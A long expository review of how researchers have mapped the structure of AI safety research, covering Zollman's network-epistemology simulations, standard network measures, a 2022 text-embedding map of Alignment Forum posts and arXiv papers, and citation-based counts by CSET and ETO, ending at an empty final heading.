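# Measuring the communication and citation network structure of AI safety research

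## Epistemic network models and the measures they call for

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers work at universities, at the companies that build the most capable systems and at independent institutes, and they publish in conference proceedings, as preprints and on internet forums. They might form one densely connected community, in which most people soon hear of most results, or separate groups that seldom read each other's work. Several researchers have tried to find out which is the case by mapping who writes with, cites or replies to whom.

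The structure of AI safety's research network matters partly because of a result in network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of contacts in a group affects what its members come to believe. In some computer models, a group of scientists who see fewer of each other's results settles on the right answer more often, because the group does not drop a good option after a few discouraging experiments. If AI safety resembles the groups in those models, some separation between its parts could be useful. Otherwise, separation probably just slows everyone down.

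### The bandit model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman started this line of work in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), which uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study scientists. The model is built around a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. A doctor choosing between a familiar drug and a new one faces this kind of problem, as does a scientist choosing between two methods.

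The simulation below uses Zollman's numbers, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) report them in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

1. There are two options. The old one succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. The new one succeeds with probability 0.501. The simulated scientists, or agents, know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499.
2. Each agent starts with a random belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the agent gives to the new option being the better one.
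3. In each round, every agent with a belief above 0.5 tries the new option 1,000 times and counts the successes. Agents below 0.5 use the old option and learn nothing from it, since they know its rate already.
4. Each agent sees its own count and the counts of its neighbours, the agents to whom it has a link. A link is a connection in the model along which one agent sees another's results.
5. Each agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the next round begins.

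A run ends when every agent has switched to the old option or every agent is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Updating is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the new option is better divided by the probability that it is worse. If the two possible success rates are 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, each success multiplies an agent's odds by r = (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and each failure divides them by r. After s successes in n trials, the odds have changed by a factor of r^(2s − n). With ε = 0.001, r is about 1.004. An average batch of 1,000 trials has 501 successes, which raises an undecided agent's credence from 0.5 to only 0.502. Chance variation has a much larger effect, because the standard deviation of a batch is about 16 successes. A batch with 485 successes lowers the same agent's credence to 0.47. About 46 per cent of batches contain fewer than 500 successes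 and so are evidence that the new option is worse.

The results depend mostly on two features of this set-up. First, agents gather evidence only about the option they are using, so no further evidence about the new option can arrive once everyone has left it. Second, the only lasting mistake the group can make is to settle on the old option when the new one is better. If the old option is better, the agents who keep trying the new one will eventually find out, and Zollman notes that the group is then certain to end up right.

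The agents also take a neighbour's results at face value and infer nothing from the neighbour's choice of experiment, even though that choice is a clue to what the neighbour has seen elsewhere.

### One unlucky round

Zollman describes a small example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. A and B therefore stay with the old treatment, while C and D test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments come out mildly against it. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so seeing one multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

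If all four share everything, each of them counts both results, and everyone's odds fall to four ninths of what they were. The beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Because all four are below 0.5, nobody tests the new treatment again, and the group abandons it permanently. The probability of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

If the same four people sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours. C and D are no longer neighbours, so C sees only one bad result, their own, and drops to 0.41. A and B still see the results of both testers, C and D, and fall to 0.18 and 0.30 as before. D does not see C's result, ends at 0.56 and runs another experiment.

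The ring's missing links give it only a second chance, which is D's next experiment. With probability 0.6 that experiment favours the new treatment, and D climbs back to 0.66. Three favourable results in a row would lift B, who sees them, to 0.59. B would then start testing too, and C would see B's results. But with probability 0.4 D's next experiment is also unfavourable, D falls to 0.46, and the ring abandons the treatment just as the fully linked group did.

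### Speed against reliability

Those second chances make a difference over thousands of runs. Zollman simulated groups of up to ten agents in three arrangements: a ring; a wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other. Rings found the better option most often, followed by wheels and then complete networks. Complete networks were the fastest, followed by wheels and then rings.

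Zollman included the wheel because of an earlier result by Bala and Goyal. They had shown that an infinitely long line of agents, each seeing only the two next to it, always finds the better option under mild assumptions, but that this stops being true if one adds a "royal family" whom everyone watches. Zollman concluded that the harm comes from the number of links rather than the royal family's prominence, because a complete network has no prominent member and did worse than the wheel. Later in the study, success did not correlate with how unequally the links were spread.

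That later step covered every possible network of three to six agents, with 10,000 runs for each. Among the networks of six, density (the share of all possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common statistic. Clustering, or how often two neighbours of the same agent are also linked to each other, was the only other measure that noticeably improved the prediction. Less dense and less clustered networks did better. In four of the five most reliable networks, cutting any single link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were all complete, with every agent linked to every other, or within three links of being complete.

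Every six-member network succeeded in between 80 and 90 per cent of runs, while the average time to success varied between 200 and 1,400 rounds. Zollman pointed out that a small gain in reliability could require much more time, and left open whether a community should prefer reliability or speed.

Agents in a complete network easily give up on a new option because they all see the same evidence. Their odds all change by the same factor, so the whole group stops testing the option as soon as that factor outweighs the optimism of its most hopeful member. In a sparse network, a bad batch of results reaches only a few agents. Zollman compared the complete network of six agents with the most reliable one. After a disappointing round, about four times as many agents changed options in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing the new option, the complete network was almost three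 times as likely to have no testers left in the next round.

Groups with fewer links reach the truth more reliably but more slowly, a pattern Rosenstock and colleagues named the Zollman effect. They also describe a 2010 version of the model in which agents can consider any success rate between 0 and 1 instead of just two. The effect appeared there as well, and Zollman traced it to what is now called transient diversity, meaning differences of opinion that last long enough for every option to be tested and then fade. Sparse links can produce this diversity, and so can strong initial convictions, because it takes more unlucky results to change those agents' minds.

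### Where the effect disappears

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stayed the same at any parameter setting. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by rerunning the simulation with success rates for the new option from 0.501 to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100 agents and a wide range of batch sizes. Across most of these settings, they found no difference between the ring and the complete network. They never saw the order reverse, so a difference too small to detect may remain.

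The success rate has the most obvious effect. With ten agents and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was already below 2 per cent when the new option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it was zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. This is unsurprising, because a sparse network helps by limiting the spread of misleading results, and these become rare as the success rate rises. Nearly half of all batches are misleading at a success rate of 50.1 per cent, about a quarter at 51 per cent, and about one in twenty at 52.5 per cent. At 52.5 per cent, one average batch is also enough to raise an undecided agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.99.

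Small batches make the effect stronger. Rosenstock and colleagues held the success rate at 0.51 and varied the batch size from 10 to 10,000 trials. The gap between the ring and the complete network was widest for small batches, because agents who reconsider after every few trials react more often to a short unlucky run.

In larger groups, the ring's accuracy advantage over the complete network shrinks, while the extra time it needs grows. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rate of 0.501, the ring found the better option in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

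So the effect arises in hard problems, where the options are nearly equal, the samples are small and few people are involved. Rosenstock and colleagues find the practical advice that would follow odd, because good data are already scarce in these cases and the advice is to let people see even less. They would rather a field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, or keep some researchers testing an option that looks unpromising. They also discuss a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. When agents explore often enough on their own, the complete network does better than the ring.

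*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares network density with group size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods and weak ties. It finds that cutting connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, individual stubbornness and noise in transmission all work by preserving several solutions while a group moves towards agreement. A densely connected field may therefore avoid premature agreement if something other than sparse connections maintains diversity.

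Zollman is much more guarded in the 2025 survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* than in the 2007 paper. The survey concludes that there is no simple relation between a network's structure and the beliefs of the people in it, and no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. Diversity of opinion helps with difficult problems, a finding with some support from experiments on human groups, but does little for easy ones. Maintaining that diversity delays consensus, and some ways of maintaining it can polarise a community.

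The effect of clustering also depends on how people learn. If people need to hear news only once to pass it on, clustering slows its spread, because they keep telling friends who have already heard it. If people believe something only after hearing it from two or more others, clustering speeds its spread. We therefore can't interpret a measurement of clustering in a real field until we know which process is happening there.

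### What travels along a link

In Zollman's model, a link carries raw results. Real researchers also pass on opinions, and Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), argues that many contradictions between models result from this difference. Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who each collected evidence on one hypothesis for 100 rounds, and compared four communication rules under identical conditions. Agents either shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', exchanged only yes-or-no verdicts, or shared nothing.

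Sharing evidence worked best when agents read it correctly, but averaging worked best when some of them systematically over- or undervalued it, because their errors partly cancelled out. Exchanging verdicts generally did worse than not communicating at all, because a few early mistakes set off a cascade in which agents kept repeating a wrong verdict to each other until it outweighed the evidence still coming in.

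Assaad's result for shared evidence differs from Zollman's because Assaad's agents receive new evidence every round, whatever they believe. They therefore can't abandon an option and stop learning about it, which is the main danger of sharing evidence. Which result applies depends on whether discouraged researchers stop producing evidence.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) further distinguishes between sharing what theories predict and sharing how strongly one supports them. Its agents hold two rival theories at once, with a view of what each predicts and a degree of support for each. The example is combustion in the late eighteenth century, where one theory held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and the other that they absorb oxygen. In one experiment, eight agents saw only evidence about gas uptake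 and eight saw only evidence about changes in mass. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers settled on phlogiston and the mass observers on oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups came to favour oxygen. Two camps in regular contact can therefore still settle on opposite theories if they share predictions but not how strongly they support each theory.

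### The measures, on a group of six

In a simulation, the programmer decides who sees whose results. Researchers who map a real field can't observe this directly, so they count ties, which are connections that show up in data. In a co-authorship network, a tie joins two researchers who have written a paper together. In a citation network, it joins two papers, one of which cites the other. In a reply network, it joins two forum users, one of whom has commented on the other's writing. How well ties reflect who sees whose results must be assessed separately for each type of network.

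A small example is enough to define the usual measures. Ana, Ben and Cai work at one institute, and Dov, Eva and Fay at another. Six people form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so there can be at most 15 ties. The table compares four ways of connecting them: the complete network; a ring in the order named; two triangles, one per institute, joined by one tie between Cai and Dov; and the same two triangles without that tie.

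| | Ties | Density | Clustering | Largest component | Highest betweenness | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 15 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Joined triangles | 7 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 6 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Separate triangles | 6 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 1 |

Density is the number of ties divided by the number of possible ties. It falls as a group grows, even if everyone keeps the same number of contacts. In a ring, where each member has two neighbours, density is 0.40 with six members and 0.02 with 100. Low density is therefore almost inevitable in a field of several hundred people, and by itself is weak evidence that they are isolated.

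Clustering is how often two neighbours of the same person are also tied to each other. In the ring, they never are. In the joined triangles, there are ten cases of two people sharing a neighbour, and in six of them the two are also tied to each other, which gives 0.60. Some studies instead calculate the rate for each person and average the results, which gives 0.78 for the same network. Two published clustering figures may therefore differ only because the studies used different methods.

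The giant component is the largest group in a network whose members can all reach one another. The ring and the two separate triangles have the same number of ties and the same density, but the ring connects all six people, while the triangles split them into two halves. This matters for the Zollman effect because a good result can still reach everyone in the ring, though slowly, whereas if the people in one triangle give up on the better option, no result from the other triangle can reach them and change their minds. Where accuracy matters most, Zollman advised limiting information without disconnecting the network.

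Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people. In the joined triangles, Cai's colleagues Ana and Ben can reach the three people at the other institute only through Cai, so Cai lies on the shortest path for six of the ten pairs among the other five people. Dov's position is the same. If someone with a high value left, the network would split or many routes through it would become longer.

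Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group, here the same institute. The word can also mean the tendency of people to seek out others like themselves. In the joined triangles, homophily is six ties out of seven, or 0.86. In the complete network, where everyone is tied to everyone regardless of institute, it is still 0.40, because six of the 15 possible pairs are colleagues. If one institute had five people and the other had one, homophily in the complete network would be 0.67.

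These numbers therefore need a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what a measure would be by chance. One simple null model for the joined triangles scatters their seven ties at random over the 15 pairs. Clustering then averages a little under 0.4 and homophily 0.4, and the observed clustering of 0.60 and homophily of 0.86 should count as high relative to those values rather than to zero. Stricter null models preserve more of the original network, such as the number of ties each person has. The choice of null model matters a great deal for co-authorship, because a single paper signed by all six people produces the complete network, with a clustering of 1, whether or not they ever speak again. A suitable null model for such data keeps the number of authors on each paper and shuffles who they are.

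All of this depends on the corpus boundary, the rule that decides which papers, posts or people count as part of the field. Suppose a study of the joined triangles covers only journal papers, and Cai writes only on a forum. Without Cai, the other five people form a pair and a triangle with no link between them. The field would look divided only because the study left out the person who connects it.

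### What a modeller would need to know

Applying a bandit model to a real field requires knowing who sees whose results. Ties such as co-authorship and citation show only part of this. Two co-authors have seen the results of their joint paper, but someone can read a rival group's work for years without citing it or replying to it. It would also help to know whether the reader took away data, a verdict or a general sense of which approach was doing well, because the models give different results for each.

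How fast results travel also matters. In Zollman's model, agents see their neighbours' results before they next choose an option. If an experiment takes a month and the paper appears a year later, its readers have made a dozen choices in the meantime, and the network informing those choices is sparser than the citation map. Adding up ties over ten years is also misleading, because the map then shows connections that never existed at the same time.

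Finally, applying the model requires knowing who is working on rival approaches, which is the information that maps of ties most often lack. The model applies to people choosing between competing approaches, where leaving an approach means learning no more about it. Zollman notes that if work on one approach also provides information about the other, a group that has abandoned the better one can still return to it. The network's effect also depends on how many people are choosing between the same two approaches, which may be ten in a field of a thousand, and on how large the difference between the approaches is. That difference determines whether the problem is hard enough for the network to matter, and nobody knows it until the work is done.

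## A 2022 map of forum posts and preprints

A substantial part of AI safety research appears outside journals. Researchers post it on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site that opened in 2018, or on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before peer review. A map that left out either would miss many people in the field. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues assembled the first large dataset to include both forum posts and papers for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They call the field AI alignment research and count work on governance as part of it.

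The 2022 dataset contains 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv manuscripts and 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites. Wiki entries, transcripts of talks and interviews, newsletter summaries, reports and books bring the total to about 6,000. A comparison set contains some 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a broader forum, and about 2,700 papers from neighbouring and unrelated research.

The analysis covers only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, the two largest sources that did not duplicate others. Kirchner and colleagues thought this would cause little bias, because people often repost or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

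### From text to clusters

Kirchner and colleagues compared the articles using SPECTER, a language model that turns a title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so the distance between two vectors can be used to measure how different two articles are.

Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained the model on citations. They used about 684,000 sets of three papers: a starting paper, one that it cites and one that it does not. For each set, training reduced the quantity

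max(d(start, cited) − d(start, uncited) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two vectors. The quantity is zero once the uncited paper is at least one unit further away than the cited one. If the two distances are 3.0 and 3.4, it is 0.6, and training moves the cited paper closer and the uncited one away. About two in five of the uncited papers came from the reference lists of papers that the starting paper did cite. These were harder to separate, because they tend to be on related subjects.

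Once trained, SPECTER uses only a paper's title and abstract, not its citations. If it places two alignment papers close together, their wording resembles that of papers that cite each other in the scientific literature at large, whether or not these two do.

Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which starts from a chosen number of centres. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups after comparing how closely the articles fitted their centres with different numbers of groups, and acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective.

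The procedure doesn't name the groups it produces, so Kirchner and colleagues named each one by looking at who had written the most articles in it. They then checked the names against the most frequent words.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Main medium | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | AI systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
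| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models | 593 | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

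The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 articles in total. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is best to treat the sizes as approximate.

Theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Some of this pattern could come from the method. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, and the opening paragraphs of a forum post read differently from an abstract, so forum posts might cluster together partly because of their style. Kirchner and colleagues did find that the two media blend into each other on the map, which suggests that style is not the whole explanation. A better test would be to check whether the paper and forum versions of the same work fall in the same cluster, but Kirchner and colleagues don't report one.

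### Authors and output

Most researchers in the dataset had written fewer than five articles. Six had written more than 60: Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Sergey Levine.

This concentration is strongest in alignment foundations. The article counts of the five most prolific authors there add up to 444, or at most 45 per cent of the cluster. In tool alignment, the top five's counts add up to 75, or at most 13 per cent. These are upper limits because an article that two of the five wrote together counts twice. The counts don't measure how many people read the articles.

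Forum posts usually have one author and almost always fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers have more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the forum's software, which did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. They also suggest that the forum's emphasis on speed discourages large collaborations, and that some people listed on arXiv papers may have contributed little.

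This would badly distort a co-authorship network built from the same data. A post by one person adds no ties, however many people discussed the draft, while a paper with 60 authors adds 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770. Forum writers would look isolated and people who co-wrote a few very large papers would look closely connected, regardless of how much contact they had.

### The missing preprints

The dataset first seemed to show that the number of alignment papers on arXiv had fallen sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, so they could easily have missed recent ones.

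To find out, they trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers cited in them. It was moderately accurate. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. It also correctly rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

They then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75 per cent. This produced 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the number of arXiv papers grew as quickly as the number of forum posts, and the apparent fall disappeared.

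The share of forum posts depends heavily on which papers the corpus includes. Forum posts make up 75 per cent of the two sources combined in the original collection, but only about 30 per cent once the new papers are added. Neither figure is clearly right, since the original collection missed recent papers and the classifier, given its accuracy, probably included some that have little to do with alignment.

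The table of clusters comes from the analysis before the repair, so it probably under-represents recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues redrew the map with the new papers and found that the clusters remained intact. That is somewhat reassuring, but the classifier had selected papers whose SPECTER vectors resembled those of the original papers, so most of them were likely to fit the existing map. Any kind of work entirely missing from the first collection would probably have scored too low to be included.

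### Would another method find the same groups?

K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, even when the articles are spread evenly over the map. The five clusters are therefore not evidence that the field has five parts, or that it is divided at all. They would be more convincing if other methods produced them too.

No one has repeated the whole analysis with a different language model, but Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten such models, including SPECTER, on 500,000 publications from 26 disciplines. The models arranged the disciplines in largely similar ways but differed much more in how they placed individual papers. Of the 25 papers each model placed closest to a given one, within the same discipline and five-year period, two models shared only about eight on average.

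Giving a model only the title, instead of the title and abstract, also replaced about 71 per cent of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours. This is relevant to the forum posts, for which Kirchner and colleagues had to use opening paragraphs in place of abstracts. Treny Ortega did not test k-means groups, which may be more stable than lists of neighbours. But alignment research is a small part of science, and the models' agreement about whole disciplines is weak evidence that they would divide alignment research in the same way.

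*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers. Its four clusters cover human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, machine learning methods, and cybersecurity. None matches alignment foundations, the largest cluster in the 2022 map. This is unsurprising, because that cluster consists mostly of forum posts, which a peer-reviewed corpus excludes.

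An annual review of technical AI safety tried automated clustering on the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers collected for its 2025 edition, but reports in *Methodology* that "it wasn't very good". The reviewers instead sorted about 800 links by hand into some 70 research agendas and allowed the same work to appear under several. K-means puts each article in exactly one group, which is awkward for a paper that could fit in two, such as one that uses reinforcement learning to study human preferences.

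### Similar text is not contact

Even perfectly stable text clusters would not show who communicates with whom, because two groups can write alike without reading each other. If a team in Beijing and a team in Berkeley both study how AI systems learn human preferences, their abstracts will use many of the same words, and the map will place those abstracts close together even if neither team has heard of the other.

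It is just as easy to mistake a gap between clusters for a gap between people. Ana and Ben, two colleagues from the six-person example, might talk every day, but if Ana writes about decision theory and Ben about language models, their articles would fall into separate clusters. Even one person's articles can fall into several clusters. In the 2022 data, Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Christiano in two.

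The map also doesn't show how ideas move between the forum and arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues' dataset includes 420 article summaries from a newsletter on alignment research, which its writers often reposted or announced on the forum, so someone who reads only the forum could still learn about an arXiv paper. Kirchner and colleagues note that researchers also exchange ideas through instant messages and semi-public drafts. None of this communication affects an article's position on the map.

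Position on the map also partly reflects when an article appeared, and alignment foundations is the oldest of the five clusters. Two clusters can therefore be far apart because their articles date from different years, even if the later authors had read the earlier work carefully.

The map is still some evidence about the field's social structure. SPECTER received no author names, yet different people dominate different clusters, which would be surprising if subject were unrelated to who works with whom. The clusters are therefore a reasonable guide to where to look for separate communities, but testing whether they exist requires data on ties, such as citations or forum replies. The text clusters are also unrelated to clustering in the network sense.

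Text clusters are not much better at identifying rival approaches, which a bandit model also requires. Two teams testing competing solutions to the same problem will probably share most of their vocabulary and end up in one cluster. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar text does not imply similar methods or research agendas.

### Later datasets

Volunteers at AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site also called Stampy, maintain the successor to the collection used in the 2022 analysis, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. The published version contains 14,271 documents from the Alignment Forum, arXiv, blogs and video channels, with selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

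Each record has the full text, authors and date, so the dataset can be used to build a co-authorship network. Some records also have a field for the titles in a paper's bibliography, which would help with a citation network. Forum posts have a field for the number of comments but none for who commented, so a reply network would need another source.

In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, posted on LessWrong, Corm (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude search for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which yielded about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety, summarised and tagged them, and recorded their authors and years. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

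It covers forum posts much less well than the 2022 dataset does. Corm notes that selecting by citation under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, and favours work related to the 350 starting papers. This method also tends to miss papers from 2020 and 2021, which could not cite anything published later.

The rule of three citations is a serious problem for anyone studying isolation. If a group of researchers never cites the starting papers, its work can enter the database only through Claude's first search or a later suggestion. The papers that enter through the rule are all connected to the starting set by construction. A citation network built from this database would therefore look more connected than the field is, because the selection leaves out the groups most likely to be isolated.

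## Citation clusters in the published literature

A citation is better evidence of contact than similar wording, because authors have usually at least looked at the papers they cite. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used citations to distinguish safety work from the rest of machine learning. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose Map of Science draws on several large publication databases and clusters papers that cite one another heavily.

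### How the map finds safety research

Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of work. Robustness research deals with AI systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, for example under deliberate attack. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of receiving it as a fixed formula. The search had four steps:

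1. They listed search terms for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They kept every cluster in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained a term and at least half were about AI. This left 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and discarded those on other subjects, which left 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant. This left eight, with 15,197 papers.

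The second step sets a low bar because once a cluster qualifies, the count includes all its papers, even those that contain none of the search terms. But a safety paper that mostly cites ordinary reinforcement learning will probably end up in a reinforcement learning cluster and be left out of the count.

| Area | What the cluster contains | Papers | Relevant to safety (±10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
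| Robustness | Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Many techniques, mostly for neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
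| Reward learning | Robots learning from human demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Two rows have two percentages each because the main text and the appendix give different figures. With either set of figures, a little over 12,000 of the papers are relevant.

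Robustness is the most cohesive area, and the cluster on adversarial examples alone holds 29 per cent of all the papers. Reward learning fits less well within AI safety. Its three clusters belong to research on human-robot interaction, much of which aims to make robots more responsive to their users, with no particular concern for safety.

The United States published the most papers in all three areas. China's output on robustness grew quickly between 2018 and 2020 but stayed well below the American total. The European Union came second in reward learning, ahead of China, and a close second in interpretability, perhaps because its 2016 privacy law raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

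Toner and Acharya repeated the search with Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters. Chinese safety researchers seem either to publish in English or to cite enough English-language work that their papers fall into the same clusters as everyone else's. This is mild evidence against a separate Chinese literature, although it doesn't show that researchers elsewhere cite the Chinese work in return.

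A ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, about 41 per cent of which seemed relevant, contained general writing about AI risk. Its most cited works include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn worries about advanced AI into tasks for machine learning researchers. *Concrete Problems* appeared with the philosophy and futurism rather than in any of the eight technical clusters, so its citation ties to general writing on AI risk were probably stronger than its ties to any one of those clusters.

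Toner and Acharya do not report how many citations run between the clusters, so their findings do not show how isolated the clusters are from each other. As with the 2022 text map, clusters alone do not prove division. The cluster boundaries also change over time. When CSET updated the map in August 2021, before the brief appeared, the eight clusters ceased to exist in their original form, though each had a fairly similar successor.

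### Counting papers one at a time

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) classifies individual papers instead of whole clusters. ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, monitoring and testing. It usually leaves out research agendas, arguments about what fairness is, and most work on privacy. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify, so much of the theoretical writing on the Alignment Forum would probably not qualify even if ETO's database included it.

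To apply the definition, CSET staff labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were correct for at least 74 per cent of the papers they selected. It used these rules to label a larger set of papers, trained a classifier on that set and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO asks readers to treat the counts as estimates.

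The first two analyses, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*, both put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research. CSET's eight clusters came to less than 1 per cent, and ETO's broader definition probably explains most of the difference. The newest figures are on the *AI safety* page of ETO's *Research Almanac*, which ETO last updated in August 2026. In the table, "top-cited" means the most cited tenth of each year's papers.

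| | First analysis | Second analysis | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (implied by the national shares) |
| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% | not given |
| All articles: US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| All articles: Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles: US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
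| Top-cited articles: Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

A change in the data probably explains much of the apparent halving of the American share of top-cited papers. The 2026 release dropped 2018 from the period covered by the second analysis and added 2024, and the number of articles with US authors fell from about 13,500 to 11,829. With otherwise unchanged data, this would mean that American researchers published fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018, but ETO reports that their output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new release uses improved data on authors' affiliations and a revised classification of research fields. The three columns therefore can't be read as a trend.

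Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Google were among the leading organisations in the first two analyses. In the 2026 release, Carnegie Mellon has the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), while Tsinghua has the largest number of top-cited articles. The ten most active companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. These counts may therefore be a poor description of AI safety for readers who use the term to mean the work of those two companies and the groups around them.

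### What a keyword search finds

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, defined the field much more narrowly. They searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 documents published up to June 2025.

A search like this finds work that uses the label, so it misses a paper on adversarial examples that never mentions AI safety. It also misses forum posts and most preprints, and it includes some irrelevant documents, such as a review of batteries for aircraft that is among the 20 most cited. The national shares also differ greatly from ETO's. British authors contributed to 19 per cent of the 608 documents but only 4 per cent of the articles in ETO's 2026 release. In so small a collection, one researcher can affect the rankings. The University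 of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place with 25 documents, and its researcher Roman Yampolskiy also has 25.

Azmi and colleagues write that governance papers form relatively isolated clusters, with less than 10 per cent cross-referencing. The 10 per cent figure should carry very little weight. The map they refer to shows which keywords appear together, and they present no map of citations, so readers can't check the figure. Their totals are also unreliable, with 3,971 citations in one place and 6,071 in another.

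### What a citation shows

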